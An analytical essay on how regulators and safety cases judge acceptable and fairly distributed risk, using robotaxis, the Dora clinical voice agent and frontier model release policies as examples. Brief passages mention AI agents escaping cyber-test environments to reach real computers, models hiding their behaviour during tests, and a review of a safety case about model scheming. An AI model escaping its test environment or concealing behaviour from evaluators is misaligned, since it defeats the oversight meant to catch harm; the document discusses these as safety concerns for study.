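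A low average can also hide much greater danger to some people. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, often young people, so HSE took enforcement action. In its guidelines, HSE also tells assessors to work out the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a dangerous plant. Someone assessing Waymo's taxis could do the same for a child who takes a school bus every day.

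Limits on individual risk do not deal with large accidents. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of releasing a gas cloud that would kill 50 of its 10,000 neighbours, with the wind determining which 50. Each neighbour's yearly risk is then about 1 in 800,000, only slightly above the broadly acceptable level. The plant would still fail HSE's test for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

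HSE's reason is that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, although the net risk is the same. HSE took the criterion from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the danger to local people, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial sites. Even if regulators extended it to robotaxis, a fleet that killed people one at a time would never breach it.

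### What counts as reasonably practicable

Since the upper limits are so high, most decisions depend on the ALARP test. Its legal meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", where the risk is insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

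This puts the burden of proof on the owner and favours safety. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents $N$ expected deaths, and $V$ is the value placed on preventing one death, the owner may refuse it only if

$$C > F \times V \times N$$

where $F$ is the disproportion factor. HSE believes that $F$ should rise with the level of risk, but has no formula for it.

Suppose that 20,000 pedestrians regularly walk along the streets that a robotaxi company uses. Better sensors would cut each pedestrian's yearly risk of death from 5 in a million to 2 in a million, and would last ten years. The expected number of deaths prevented is

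$$20{,}000 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10 = 0.6$$

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.2 million. With a factor of 3, the company must fit the sensors if they cost less than £3.6 million, or £18 a year for each pedestrian. The £2 million and the factor of 3 are both assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The upper limit doesn't affect the answer, because even the original risk is only a twentieth of that limit.

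The company cannot argue that it is unable to afford the sensors, since HSE ignores a firm's ability to pay. It can subtract any savings from the sensors, such as lower repair bills, from the cost. Among several options, it must choose the one with the least risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose the first set of sensors costs £2 million, and a better set costs £4 million and cuts the risk to 1 in a million. The better set prevents 0.8 deaths, so the company could refuse it only if it cost more than £4.8 million. HSE compares each option with the present situation, so its guidelines appear to require the better set, even though the extra £2 million prevents only 0.2 more deaths, or £10 million per death prevented.

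HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. But the second example doesn't say how likely the explosion is, so the conclusion is less obvious than it seems. With the figures used for the sensors, preventing 150 deaths would justify spending up to £900 million if the explosion were otherwise certain, but £1 million would be too much if its probability were below 1 in 900.

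The factor itself is in dispute. In 2011, a judgment in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute (Nail, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, 2025). Nail's law firm proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended this in November 2025. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk.

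The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes planned before the end of the year. The government complains that nuclear regulators aim to keep the public's radiation dose from a site to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It says this leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. That is a fair argument against spending heavily on very small risks, especially if the expense delays cleaner power. But a lower factor would also move some risk onto other people. If $F$ fell to 1 in the sensor example, the company could refuse any sensors that cost more than £1.2 million, and the pedestrians would bear the remaining risk.

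HSE is separately reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. It does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

### When a precaution endangers someone else

Suppose the company changes its software instead of its sensors. Over ten years, the new version would prevent 0.6 passenger deaths and cause 0.4 more deaths among the 20,000 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 0.2, which is worth £0.4 million, or £1.2 million with the factor of 3. The change therefore passes a test of total risk. Under that test, the ALARP rule also requires the company to make the change if it costs less than £1.2 million.

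HSE's guidelines deal with such transfers in two ways. If the transferred risk comes from the same hazard, the assessor subtracts it from the measure's benefit. HSE's example is a ventilation system that protects employees by pumping fumes outside, where the public breathes them. If the transferred risk comes from a different hazard, the operator must control it separately and reduce it to ALARP. For instance, screens on scaffolding protect pedestrians from falling objects, but the workers who put them up may fall. The operator should install the screens and make the work as safe as reasonably practicable, unless the remaining danger to the workers is greater than the danger to the pedestrians.

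A collision is presumably the same hazard whether it kills a passenger or a pedestrian, so the company would subtract 0.4 from 0.6 and go ahead. If an inspector decided that the hazards were different, the company would still go ahead, because 0.4 is less than 0.6, but it would also have to look for ways to protect the pedestrians. At the same values, it might have to spend up to £2.4 million to prevent those 0.4 deaths.

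HSE's distinction depends on the kind of danger, as in the rows of Graham and Wiener's table, not on who bears it. The subtraction also fits awkwardly with the stricter limit for the public. HSE lets a worker face ten times as much risk as a member of the public, yet its ventilation example gives no extra weight to the public's share of the fumes. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ at zero in the weak version of the non-harm principle. The software would prevent a net 0.2 deaths but shift 0.4 onto others, so it would fail for anyone who set $\lambda$ above 0.5.

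A defender of the framework can answer that the upper limit already protects each person, and that below it officials should save as many lives as possible. But the limit gives the pedestrians very little protection here. Spread evenly, the 0.4 deaths raise each pedestrian's yearly risk from 5 to 7 in a million, far below the limit of 100 in a million. If the whole increase fell on 300 residents of one dangerous street, each would face an extra yearly risk of about 133 in a million, and the company would have to change its plans.

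Other guidance leaves more room for fairness. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* says that designers should, where appropriate, consider the balance of risk between workers and the public. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, includes the condition that no group or individual faces relatively high risks that are not ALARP. A similar rule for robotaxis could help the people on the dangerous street. Neither document requires, as Hansson would, that the people who receive a transferred risk benefit from it or agree to it.

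### Acceptable risk in AI rules

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable. It sets no numerical limits like HSE's and does not settle which principle providers should use to make the judgement. As van Lier and colleagues explain, the judgement has to cover the system's intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

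Suppose software that sorts emergency patients by urgency saves six people a year with typical heart attacks but leads to four more deaths among patients with unusual symptoms. The provider could call the residual risk acceptable because two fewer people die overall, while a hospital could call it unacceptable because the additional deaths are all among patients with unusual symptoms. It is not clear from Article 9(5) which of them is right.

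Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, considers this leniency typical of early laws on a new technology, which accept some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment. He thinks the Act pays limited attention to fundamental rights because it is mainly a product safety law. The European Parliament added an assessment of the effects on those rights, but Mantelero thinks there is still little experience of carrying one out for AI.

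The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework is clearer about whom to consider, since it covers residual risk to users and communities as well as to the organisation. However, NIST deliberately leaves the level of tolerable risk to organisations, communities, regulators and sector standards. A company could therefore follow the framework carefully and still choose a level of risk that the community would reject.

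Van Lier and colleagues try to fill this gap for robots that continue to learn after their designers have finished with them. In their view, residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. There must be credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether minor risks could add up to a serious one.
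- It is justified. The decision to tolerate the risk must be one that people can defend publicly, including to those who bear it. Customers or even a majority may accept a technology only because the people affected lack information or alternatives.
- Its assessment is open to revision. A playground that was once safe may burn children as summers get hotter, and a robot may likewise become dangerous when its surroundings change.

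The first and third conditions resemble HSE's requirements to reduce risks and review them. The second goes further, because it could rule out the software that endangers pedestrians even if total deaths fell and everyone's risk stayed below the upper limit. But van Lier and colleagues do not say how large a benefit would justify a given burden, so two careful assessors could still disagree.

They propose introducing robots in stages, beginning in places such as museums and hospitals, where staff can supervise them and stop the trial. Only robots that do well there would go into private homes. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but the first museum visitors and hospital patients would bear more of that harm than later users. As with Uber's tests in Tempe, someone would have to explain to these people why they should face the risk first.

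A company can also make a risk look acceptable by counting only its own losses. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a method for deciding how a company should run a language model, including when the system should use a stronger model, ask a person or decline to answer. If $U$ is the value of an average request, $C_{\text{run}}$ the cost of computing, retries and human review, and $p_k$ and $L_k$ the probability and cost of each type of failure, the net value of a request in money is

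$$U - \left(C_{\text{run}} + \sum_k p_k L_k\right)$$

Suppose an assistant manages customers' accounts, and each request is worth £1 and costs 10p to run. Once in 1,000 requests, it closes a stranger's account by mistake. Each mistake costs the company £50 in staff time and the stranger £2,000. If the company counts only its own losses, each request has an average net value of 85p. If it also counts the stranger's loss, the average is minus £1.15, and it should not run the assistant in this form.

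Abbas and colleagues warn that a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim. They would count the damage to everyone affected. They also recognise that some harms should not have a price, and they put a fixed cap on the probability of each. By default, the capped harms include any harm to people who did not accept the risk. The caps must hold for each affected group as well as on average, and the company should not set them alone.

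This proposal is closer to the British upper limit than to the ALARP calculation, and it would protect the pedestrians better than HSE's subtraction does. If the cap for pedestrians were 6 in a million a year, the software that raised their risk to 7 in a million would fail however many passengers it saved. But Abbas and colleagues define their caps per request, whereas HSE's limits cover a person's risk over a year. A cap of one in a million per request would still allow ten severe failures a day in a service that handled 10 million requests a day. The proposal is also conceptual, and no experiment has tested whether companies could apply it.

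### When nobody knows the probability

HSE could compare its limits with accident records from industries that had existed for generations, but a new AI system has no such record. If nobody dies in $n$ person-years of exposure, a standard statistical rule puts the yearly risk of death below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, assuming deaths are independent and the system does not change.

The robotaxi company would need 30,000 person-years without a death to show in this way that the average pedestrian's risk is below 1 in 10,000. Its 20,000 pedestrians would provide that in 18 months. It would need 3 million person-years to show that the risk is below one in a million. That would take 150 years, and a major software update could restart the count.

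Engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident at a chemical plant from the failure rates of its valves and pumps. Estimating risk is harder for a system whose behaviour depends on what it has learned. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainties, which designers can study with evidence, from unknowns, such as what a robot will learn or what people will use it for. Designers can imagine scenarios for the unknowns but do not know how probable each one is.

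A precise calculation can also rest on a false assumption. Before Anthropic's cyber tests, an assessor who believed the models could reach only simulated targets would have put the chance of a model breaking into a real company close to zero. The rate of one harmful run in 23,500 became known only after the tests.

*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the British framework's three regions as applying even to risks that no one can quantify. In most cases, HSE's inspectors compare what a company does with established good practice. This works well for scaffolding, but good practice for AI is new and changes quickly. HSE also warns that a practice may be universal in an industry without being good. For example, by mid-2026 several organisations had run cyber tests from which agents could reach real computers on the internet, which made this a fairly common practice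 but not a good one.

Another approach is to use the ALARP calculation to find how much a precaution must reduce the risk before it is required. Suppose that stronger isolation for a cyber test costs £100,000 and could prevent a break-in that would cost outsiders £10 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, the tester must pay for the isolation if it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 300. The tester only has to judge whether the reduction is larger than that, which someone who has seen agents escape from similar environments could probably do.

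The method is much less useful for a catastrophe, where experts' estimates may differ by a factor of thousands and fall on both sides of the threshold. HSE hopes that the disproportion factor will compensate for some errors in the estimates, but it acknowledges that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely and very severe accidents. It also accepts that some hazards have such extreme consequences that society would refuse exposure to them, however small the probability. A regulator could ban such a hazard without any calculation. But officials who always assume the worst may forbid useful technologies because of unrealistic scenarios, a fault that HSE itself finds in rules based only on individual limits.

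A numerical limit can still help if the company has to show that it meets it. Uncertainty about the risk then counts against the company that wants to impose it. This requirement suits a system that could cause irreversible harm, but it is harder to defend for one like Waymo's, which seems to prevent many injuries, because the company would need years to prove that the system causes very few deaths.

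Unknown probabilities are a particular problem when risk moves between groups, because the assessor needs an estimate for each group. If the new robotaxi software prevents 0.6 passenger deaths but the number of extra pedestrian deaths could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, nobody can tell whether total risk has gone up or down. The company will probably have better data about its passengers, who have accounts and can complain through the app, than about pedestrians.

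## A safety case that asks who bears the remaining risk

A robotaxi operator could write a safety case that satisfied HSE without recording what people get in return for the risk they still face. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) presents a template, called PRAISE, for a case that must record this. A developer, operator or regulator can use it to argue that a system will be ethically acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated place.

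The template uses the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. It adds transparency to support them, because outsiders can check only what the developer discloses. Non-maleficence here forbids only unjustified harm. Porter and colleagues allow that a risk may be justified because it is small and unlikely, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding. Overriding benefits alone might justify Goodall's imagined car, which saves a net 900 lives. But PRAISE gives justice priority over the other principles, so a company that has controlled every hazard must still show that it has distributed the remaining risk fairly.

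### Goals, strategies and evidence

Porter and colleagues set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. Their example is a hypothetical robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

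| Element | Meaning | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim the operator wants others to accept | The service causes no unjustified harm to any group |
| Context | Definitions and limits | The groups at risk; the five-mile area |
| Strategy | The reasoning from smaller claims to the goal | Show that the operator has managed each hazard for each group |
| Sub-goal | A smaller claim | The operator has correctly estimated how often its cars will hit pedestrians |
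| Solution | Evidence | Results of road tests |

For each hazard, the operator has to show that it has identified the type of harm, estimated its likelihood from evidence and judged its severity. It also has to monitor the hazard for as long as the service runs. If a critic finds that the road tests were done only in daylight, she can follow the diagram upwards and see which claims no longer have enough support. The diagram alone does not prove its conclusions. They are defeasible, which means that new evidence can overturn them.

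The diagram's top goal is that using the robotaxi will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", a standard they take from Scanlon's contractualism.

### A table for each kind of effect

Separate arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy each produce a table with an entry for every affected group. For the robotaxi, these groups include passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers who build or maintain the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council.

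The table of benefits records what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to that group. Passengers might get cheaper and easier journeys, and residents might get cleaner air. The gains must be real or realistically foreseeable, and Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". By this standard, Uber could hardly have justified its tests in Tempe by counting the safer cars it hoped to build one day as a benefit to local pedestrians.

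Besides injuries, the table of remaining risks includes anxiety, the loss of privacy when the cars' cameras film people on the street, and worse detection of pedestrians who were rare in the training data. The table also includes human taxi drivers, because they may lose work. Porter and colleagues do not list these drivers among the beneficiaries, so their example contains a group that seems to bear only risk.

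The table of constraints on autonomy covers the people closest to the system. The operator has to show that the cars do not deceive people or unduly nudge them, and that the cars respond to considerations those people would endorse. For instance, a woman riding alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give or refuse informed consent, and to stop or avoid a car that malfunctions.

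Pedestrians can't individually consent to every robotaxi that passes them, so Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may consent on their behalf. This requires a regulator that examines the service first, which Arizona did not have when Uber tested its cars there.

### From the tables to a verdict

The justice argument reads the three tables together. It begins with Hansson's idea of problematic role combinations, which Porter and colleagues turn into three rules:

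- No group may bear only risk.
- No group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit may go uncompensated.
- No group that bears risk may have its autonomy unduly constrained.

If a group fails one of these tests, the operator can change the cars, the streets or the way people use the service. If no change removes the problem, Porter and colleagues' working assumption, which they do not derive from a deeper principle, is that deploying the system would not be ethically acceptable. A large benefit to everyone else therefore cannot make up for a group that gets nothing. This assumption will seldom stop a profitable service, because an operator can usually afford some compensation. It would matter more in the imagined case where software fails to recognise 100 pedestrians, since money could not compensate them for their deaths.

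Once the operator has removed the problematic combinations, it checks that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Wheelchair users may face no extra danger from the robotaxis but still fall further behind if travel becomes easier for everyone else. The new service may also mean that residents with low incomes have to go further for affordable transport. An operator could easily overlook these people if it compared only each group's average benefit with its average risk.

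Finally, a team from several disciplines meets the affected groups, or representatives they trust, and tries to agree on the distribution that remains. Porter and colleagues propose using reflective equilibrium, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The participants repeatedly compare their judgements about particular cases, their ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, and revise whatever does not fit. Someone might begin with the principle that no service may put anyone out of work, realise that this would also have ruled out ticket machines, and settle for a duty to retrain the drivers.

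The process ends when everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. In the robotaxi example, agreement might depend on changes to streets where vulnerable people walk, privacy guarantees, and retraining or new jobs for taxi drivers. The council might also have to publish air quality data and reconsider the service if pollution exceeded an agreed level.

### A shortcut through a side street

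Suppose that the cars at first keep to main roads, and that the operator pays to retrain taxi drivers. Its tables might be summarised as follows, with invented entries:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy | Role combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper, safer journeys | Crashes; misuse of travel data | Little choice of route, but they can stop the car | Acceptable |
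| Pedestrians | Fewer collisions than with human taxis | Some collisions; filming | Cannot opt out; a regulator consents for them | Acceptable if the safety gain is more than minimal |
| Taxi drivers | Paid retraining | Lost income | No control over whether the service starts | Acceptable only with the retraining |
| Residents | Cleaner air; rides home from the station | Some collisions; filming | Cannot opt out; the operator consults them | Acceptable |
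| Operator | Profit | Financial loss; lawsuits | Not assessed | Acceptable |
| City | Lower transport costs | Expense if the service fails | Not assessed | Acceptable |

Human-driven taxis injured ten people a year on these journeys, and the robotaxis injure four. The engineers propose a shortcut through a narrow residential street that human drivers have always avoided. It would shorten journeys and reduce total injuries to three a year, but one of those three would happen on the narrow street. The cars can't stop there, so the street's residents would have to get out on the main road and walk.

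The shortcut improves the total but changes the verdict, because people on that street now have more traffic, more noise and a new danger in return for a minimal benefit and no compensation. The operator would miss this if it grouped all residents in a single row, since most of them still get cleaner air and a ride home.

If the operator sends the cars back to the main road, one more person is injured each year, which a utilitarian would find hard to accept. The operator could instead pay for a safe crossing and traffic calming, and pick up residents at the end of their street. If residents gained enough from this, the cars could keep using the shortcut and total injuries would remain at three. The rules therefore do not always force a choice between fairness and fewer injuries, but they would if the operator could not compensate the residents adequately.

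### Designs with the same total risk

*A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, by Menon and Alexander, describes an earlier method that also uses Goal Structuring Notation to make this kind of choice visible. It points out that several designs can meet the ALARP standard but distribute risk differently. Anyone who chooses between them is choosing who bears the risk, even if they give cost or convenience as the reason.

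Suppose that human drivers cause 10 units of harm to car occupants and 30 to cyclists, and that engineers can remove 12 units in all:

| | Occupants | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Equal reduction for both groups | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Reduce the highest risk first | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Menon and Alexander call the equal reduction "fairness in improvement" and the attempt to bring risks to a similar level "fairness in outcome". These are two of the ten risk profiles in their method. Others prioritize the most likely accidents, catastrophic ones, or harm that falls on a particular group. A developer states its ethical motive, chooses a profile that expresses it, turns the profile into engineering requirements and provides evidence that the car meets them.

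The method deliberately allows selfish motives. A manufacturer worried about its reputation might want to reduce accidents of any kind. It could make its cars drive more smoothly, even if they then occasionally failed to detect an object. A different manufacturer, afraid of being the first whose car injures a child, might program its cars to avoid children before adults in a crash. Menon and Alexander want developers to state such reasons openly and to explain why the car's behaviour fits the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it drives. In Germany, the preference for children would conflict with the Ethics Commission's rule against distinguishing people by age.

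Disclosure lets the public object, and a company may hesitate to write down a motive it would be ashamed to defend. But a pedestrian who learns that a car puts its passengers first is no safer, and she cannot avoid every such car. Menon and Alexander do not recommend a particular set of ethical principles. PRAISE goes further by giving the pedestrian specific grounds to say that the company should not deploy the car.

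### The trial on Dora

Porter and colleagues illustrated PRAISE with an imaginary service. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a real one, Dora, an automated voice agent that telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, such as a check-up after cataract surgery. Twelve National Health Service trusts in England had commissioned Dora. The six researchers, three from York and three from Dora's developer, Ufonia, worked through the argument in four workshops.

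The evidence about patients was fairly good. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged, so it would miss about six in every 100 patients with a possible problem. It cleared 86% of those the specialist would have cleared. In routine use, 742 of 1,015 patients answered and completed the call, and 60% of those 742 no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In a separate survey, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of nine out of ten for how likely they were to recommend it.

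The tables for patients and clinicians included these entries:

| | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Convenience; consistent care; no travel costs | Less repetitive work; more time for skilled work |
| Risks | Missed symptoms; bias; loss of private data | Less practice for trainees; burnout from seeing only difficult cases; unclear legal liability |
| Autonomy | May change how they speak; can end the call | Cannot individually refuse the system; little control once the calls begin |

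The workshops covered risks to clinicians less thoroughly than risks to patients, likely in part because medical software developers have established ways of protecting patients. Ufonia had carried out a standard analysis of how the system could fail, and the health service has its own standards for managing clinical risk. These methods were not designed to find out whether a doctor's job becomes more exhausting when a machine takes all the easy calls. That also depends on the hospital, which could use the time saved for training or fill it with more difficult patients.

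A more cautious version of Dora could make this imbalance worse. If engineers lowered the threshold for flagging a patient, Dora would miss fewer problems but send more healthy patients to clinicians. Patients would be safer, but clinicians would take back some of their routine work without regaining control over the calls.

Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a problematic role combination. This conclusion depends on whether the limits on clinicians' autonomy are "undue", which they left open. They reasoned partly that individual clinicians in a public health service already have little say over the procedures they follow. That is a weak defence if this lack of control is itself unfair, because a hospital could use the same reasoning to excuse each further loss of control.

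The check on existing inequalities was more critical. Clinicians might become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for a system they had not chosen and could barely control. Patients who do not speak English as their first language, have complicated needs or dislike the telephone might get worse care than others. Even patients who cannot use Dora might benefit from the time it frees, though. On one cataract pathway, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four.

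The researchers suggested letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, making clinicians' responsibilities clear and offering clinicians more professional training. Calculating Dora's accuracy or cost would probably not have led to these concrete proposals. But the trial does not report that a hospital had put any of them into practice, and three of the method's four inventors were among the people who judged it useful.

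### General-purpose models

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York combine PRAISE with their methods for engineering safety. They call the result BIG because it is balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethical argument is at the top. Below it are arguments about the whole system, any AI model trained for a specific task, and any general-purpose model the system uses, such as a large language model.

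Their example of a system for treating sepsis shows how the levels connect. A sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model would have recommended such a change in 35% of the cases examined, whereas clinicians had made one in 3%. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, the model's figure fell to 8%. The engineers can trace a danger to patients to a detail of the training program. They can then add the remaining gap between 8% and 3% to the table of risks, where it has to be weighed against whatever patients gain from the system.

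This is harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows everything it will be used for. The same language model might advise a nurse, mark an exam and write letters for a debt collector, and each use would put different groups at risk. The lowest level of the BIG argument therefore covers the model's capabilities. For each dangerous capability, the developer has to argue either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

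Habli and colleagues want developers to rule out certain behaviours, such as a model hiding its behaviour during tests, with high confidence however the model is used. Each specific use then needs its own safety assessment. This division makes sense for hospitals and schools, which can write their own safety cases. It helps less when the user is a fraudster, who will not assess the risk to his victims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also tries to rebuild safety cases for the most advanced models on established engineering practice, and calls for attention to risks throughout a system's life, not only at deployment.

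### Who takes part and what they can reject

PRAISE depends on the affected groups, but some of them will be absent from the operator's meetings. Porter and colleagues allow representatives to attend in their place and want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented. They also recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful participants from using the discussion to defend their own interests. Choosing the representatives is still a problem. A residents' association might speak well for homeowners near the station but badly for people who sleep on the street there.

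In the Dora trial, the researchers had not yet included patient representatives or frontline clinicians, though they planned to do so in later workshops. They did quite well at imagining what clinicians might object to, but they could not find out which of those objections clinicians would treat as decisive.

Other groups are missing because they are far away or not yet born. Porter and colleagues ask whether the tables should include miners, factory workers, people who label images, and future generations harmed by environmental damage. They warn that narrowing the scope to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia", but they give no rule for where to stop. If OpenAI had drawn up such tables for ChatGPT, the result for the Kenyan labellers would have depended on whether the company included its supply chain.

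The test of reasonable rejection may not settle a dispute even when everyone is present. Porter and colleagues explain that somebody will object to almost anything, so an objection can defeat a system only if a person could maintain it while looking for terms that others with the same aim could accept. Van Lier and colleagues warn that actual agreement does not prove that a system is acceptable either.

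Suppose a 60-year-old taxi driver rejects the offer of retraining because he will never earn back what he loses. The operator replies that retraining is generous and that he is being unreasonable. Deciding between them requires a view about what the driver is owed, which is the question the test was supposed to answer. PRAISE also leaves open whether to judge complaints ex ante or ex post.

Porter and colleagues considered Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a distribution without knowing which group they belong to. They thought it more realistic to hold participants to a shared aim, because people who know they drive taxis can't easily reason as if they didn't know. Their procedure can still improve a decision by bringing out objections and possible remedies, but the only way it can break a deadlock is by going back to the rules about role combinations. Those rules protect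 the driver more firmly, because he can object that he bears the loss and gets nothing for it without first having to persuade the operator.

### Comparing unlike harms

The tables list injuries, filming, lost income and cleaner air side by side but have no common unit. Kaas and colleagues call this the problem of incommensurability, and note that even different kinds of benefit are hard to compare. Patients and clinicians have no obvious way to weigh a faster appointment against a trainee's lost practice.

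Some of the rules can be applied without a common unit. For example, if a group's entry for benefits is empty, the group clearly bears only risk. The rule about minimal benefit is harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much cleaner air makes up for being filmed every morning. Scoring every entry would not settle this, because people can score the same effects differently. Suppose the residents and their neighbours breathe the same air and pass the same cameras. Both groups score the cleaner air as 3 points, but the residents score the filming as minus 2, while the neighbours, who care more about privacy, score it as minus 5. The residents' total is then plus 1 and the neighbours' is minus 2.

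Porter and colleagues acknowledge that measurement is their main practical difficulty. Researchers still have to work out how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy and limits on autonomy, and what level of each is tolerable. In the meantime, the tables can show which entries are uncertain, and the participants can take that into account. This is more honest than giving each entry a precise but arbitrary number, but it also gives more influence to whoever leads the discussion, so the choice of participants matters even more.

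### Whether a developer will find against itself

A company that has spent years building a robotaxi has a strong incentive to conclude that its benefits are substantial and the remaining constraints are not "undue". PRAISE may make that conclusion easier to reach, because Porter and colleagues drop one of Hansson's three roles, the decision-maker. Their rules therefore do not prohibit an operator from making the decision, taking the profit and exposing only other people to physical danger. They address this power indirectly, through the independent ethicist and the warning about dominant participants.

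After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted the danger that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, as well as critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They reply that safety cases are valuable for the continuous, open thinking they encourage, and they call for more case studies of real AI systems. The reply is reasonable, but a company can produce the document without doing the thinking, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.

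A recent review of a safety case for frontier AI shows how a developer can find a problem and still approve its own system. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims without its overseers noticing. The company had itself identified important defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim), but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disagrees and argues that nobody can accept the residual risk while such doubts remain unmitigated.

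The reviewers suggest that outsiders may want to form their own view of the residual risk before reading the developer's assessment, to reduce bias. A regulator could do the same with PRAISE, which is also meant for reviews and audits. The regulator's staff could walk the robotaxi's route, talk to people along it and draw up their own list of groups before opening the operator's safety case. In the shortcut example, they would probably have given the narrow street its own row.

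## Releasing frontier models when rivals will release theirs

While a robotaxi operator can compare its cars with the human drivers they replace, companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) tend to compare themselves with one another. If one company holds back a model that could help a terrorist make a virus, a rival may release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case the first company's restraint would protect hardly anyone.

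Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist anyway, given the systems others have released or will release. If $R_1$ is the total risk in the world with the release and $R_0$ the total without it, the marginal risk is

$$M = R_1 - R_0$$

Absolute risk is all the harm the system might cause, whatever rivals do. A model can have a high absolute risk but a marginal risk of zero, or less than zero if it draws users away from something worse.

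In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. They complained that studies of dangerous advice from these models often didn't check what a person could already find with a search engine.

The baseline moves with each release. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each company can call its own addition small, but together they have added a full point. Fixing the baseline at a date prevents this drift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives a novice making a biological weapon with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023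 as an example of a baseline. These dates help decide whether a model counts as dangerous, but both companies take their rivals into account when deciding how well they have to guard it.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and one with "Critical" capability opens a new route. OpenAI promises not to release either kind until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

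The framework lets OpenAI adjust those safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's reason is that such a system would raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It may make the adjustment only on three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
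- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

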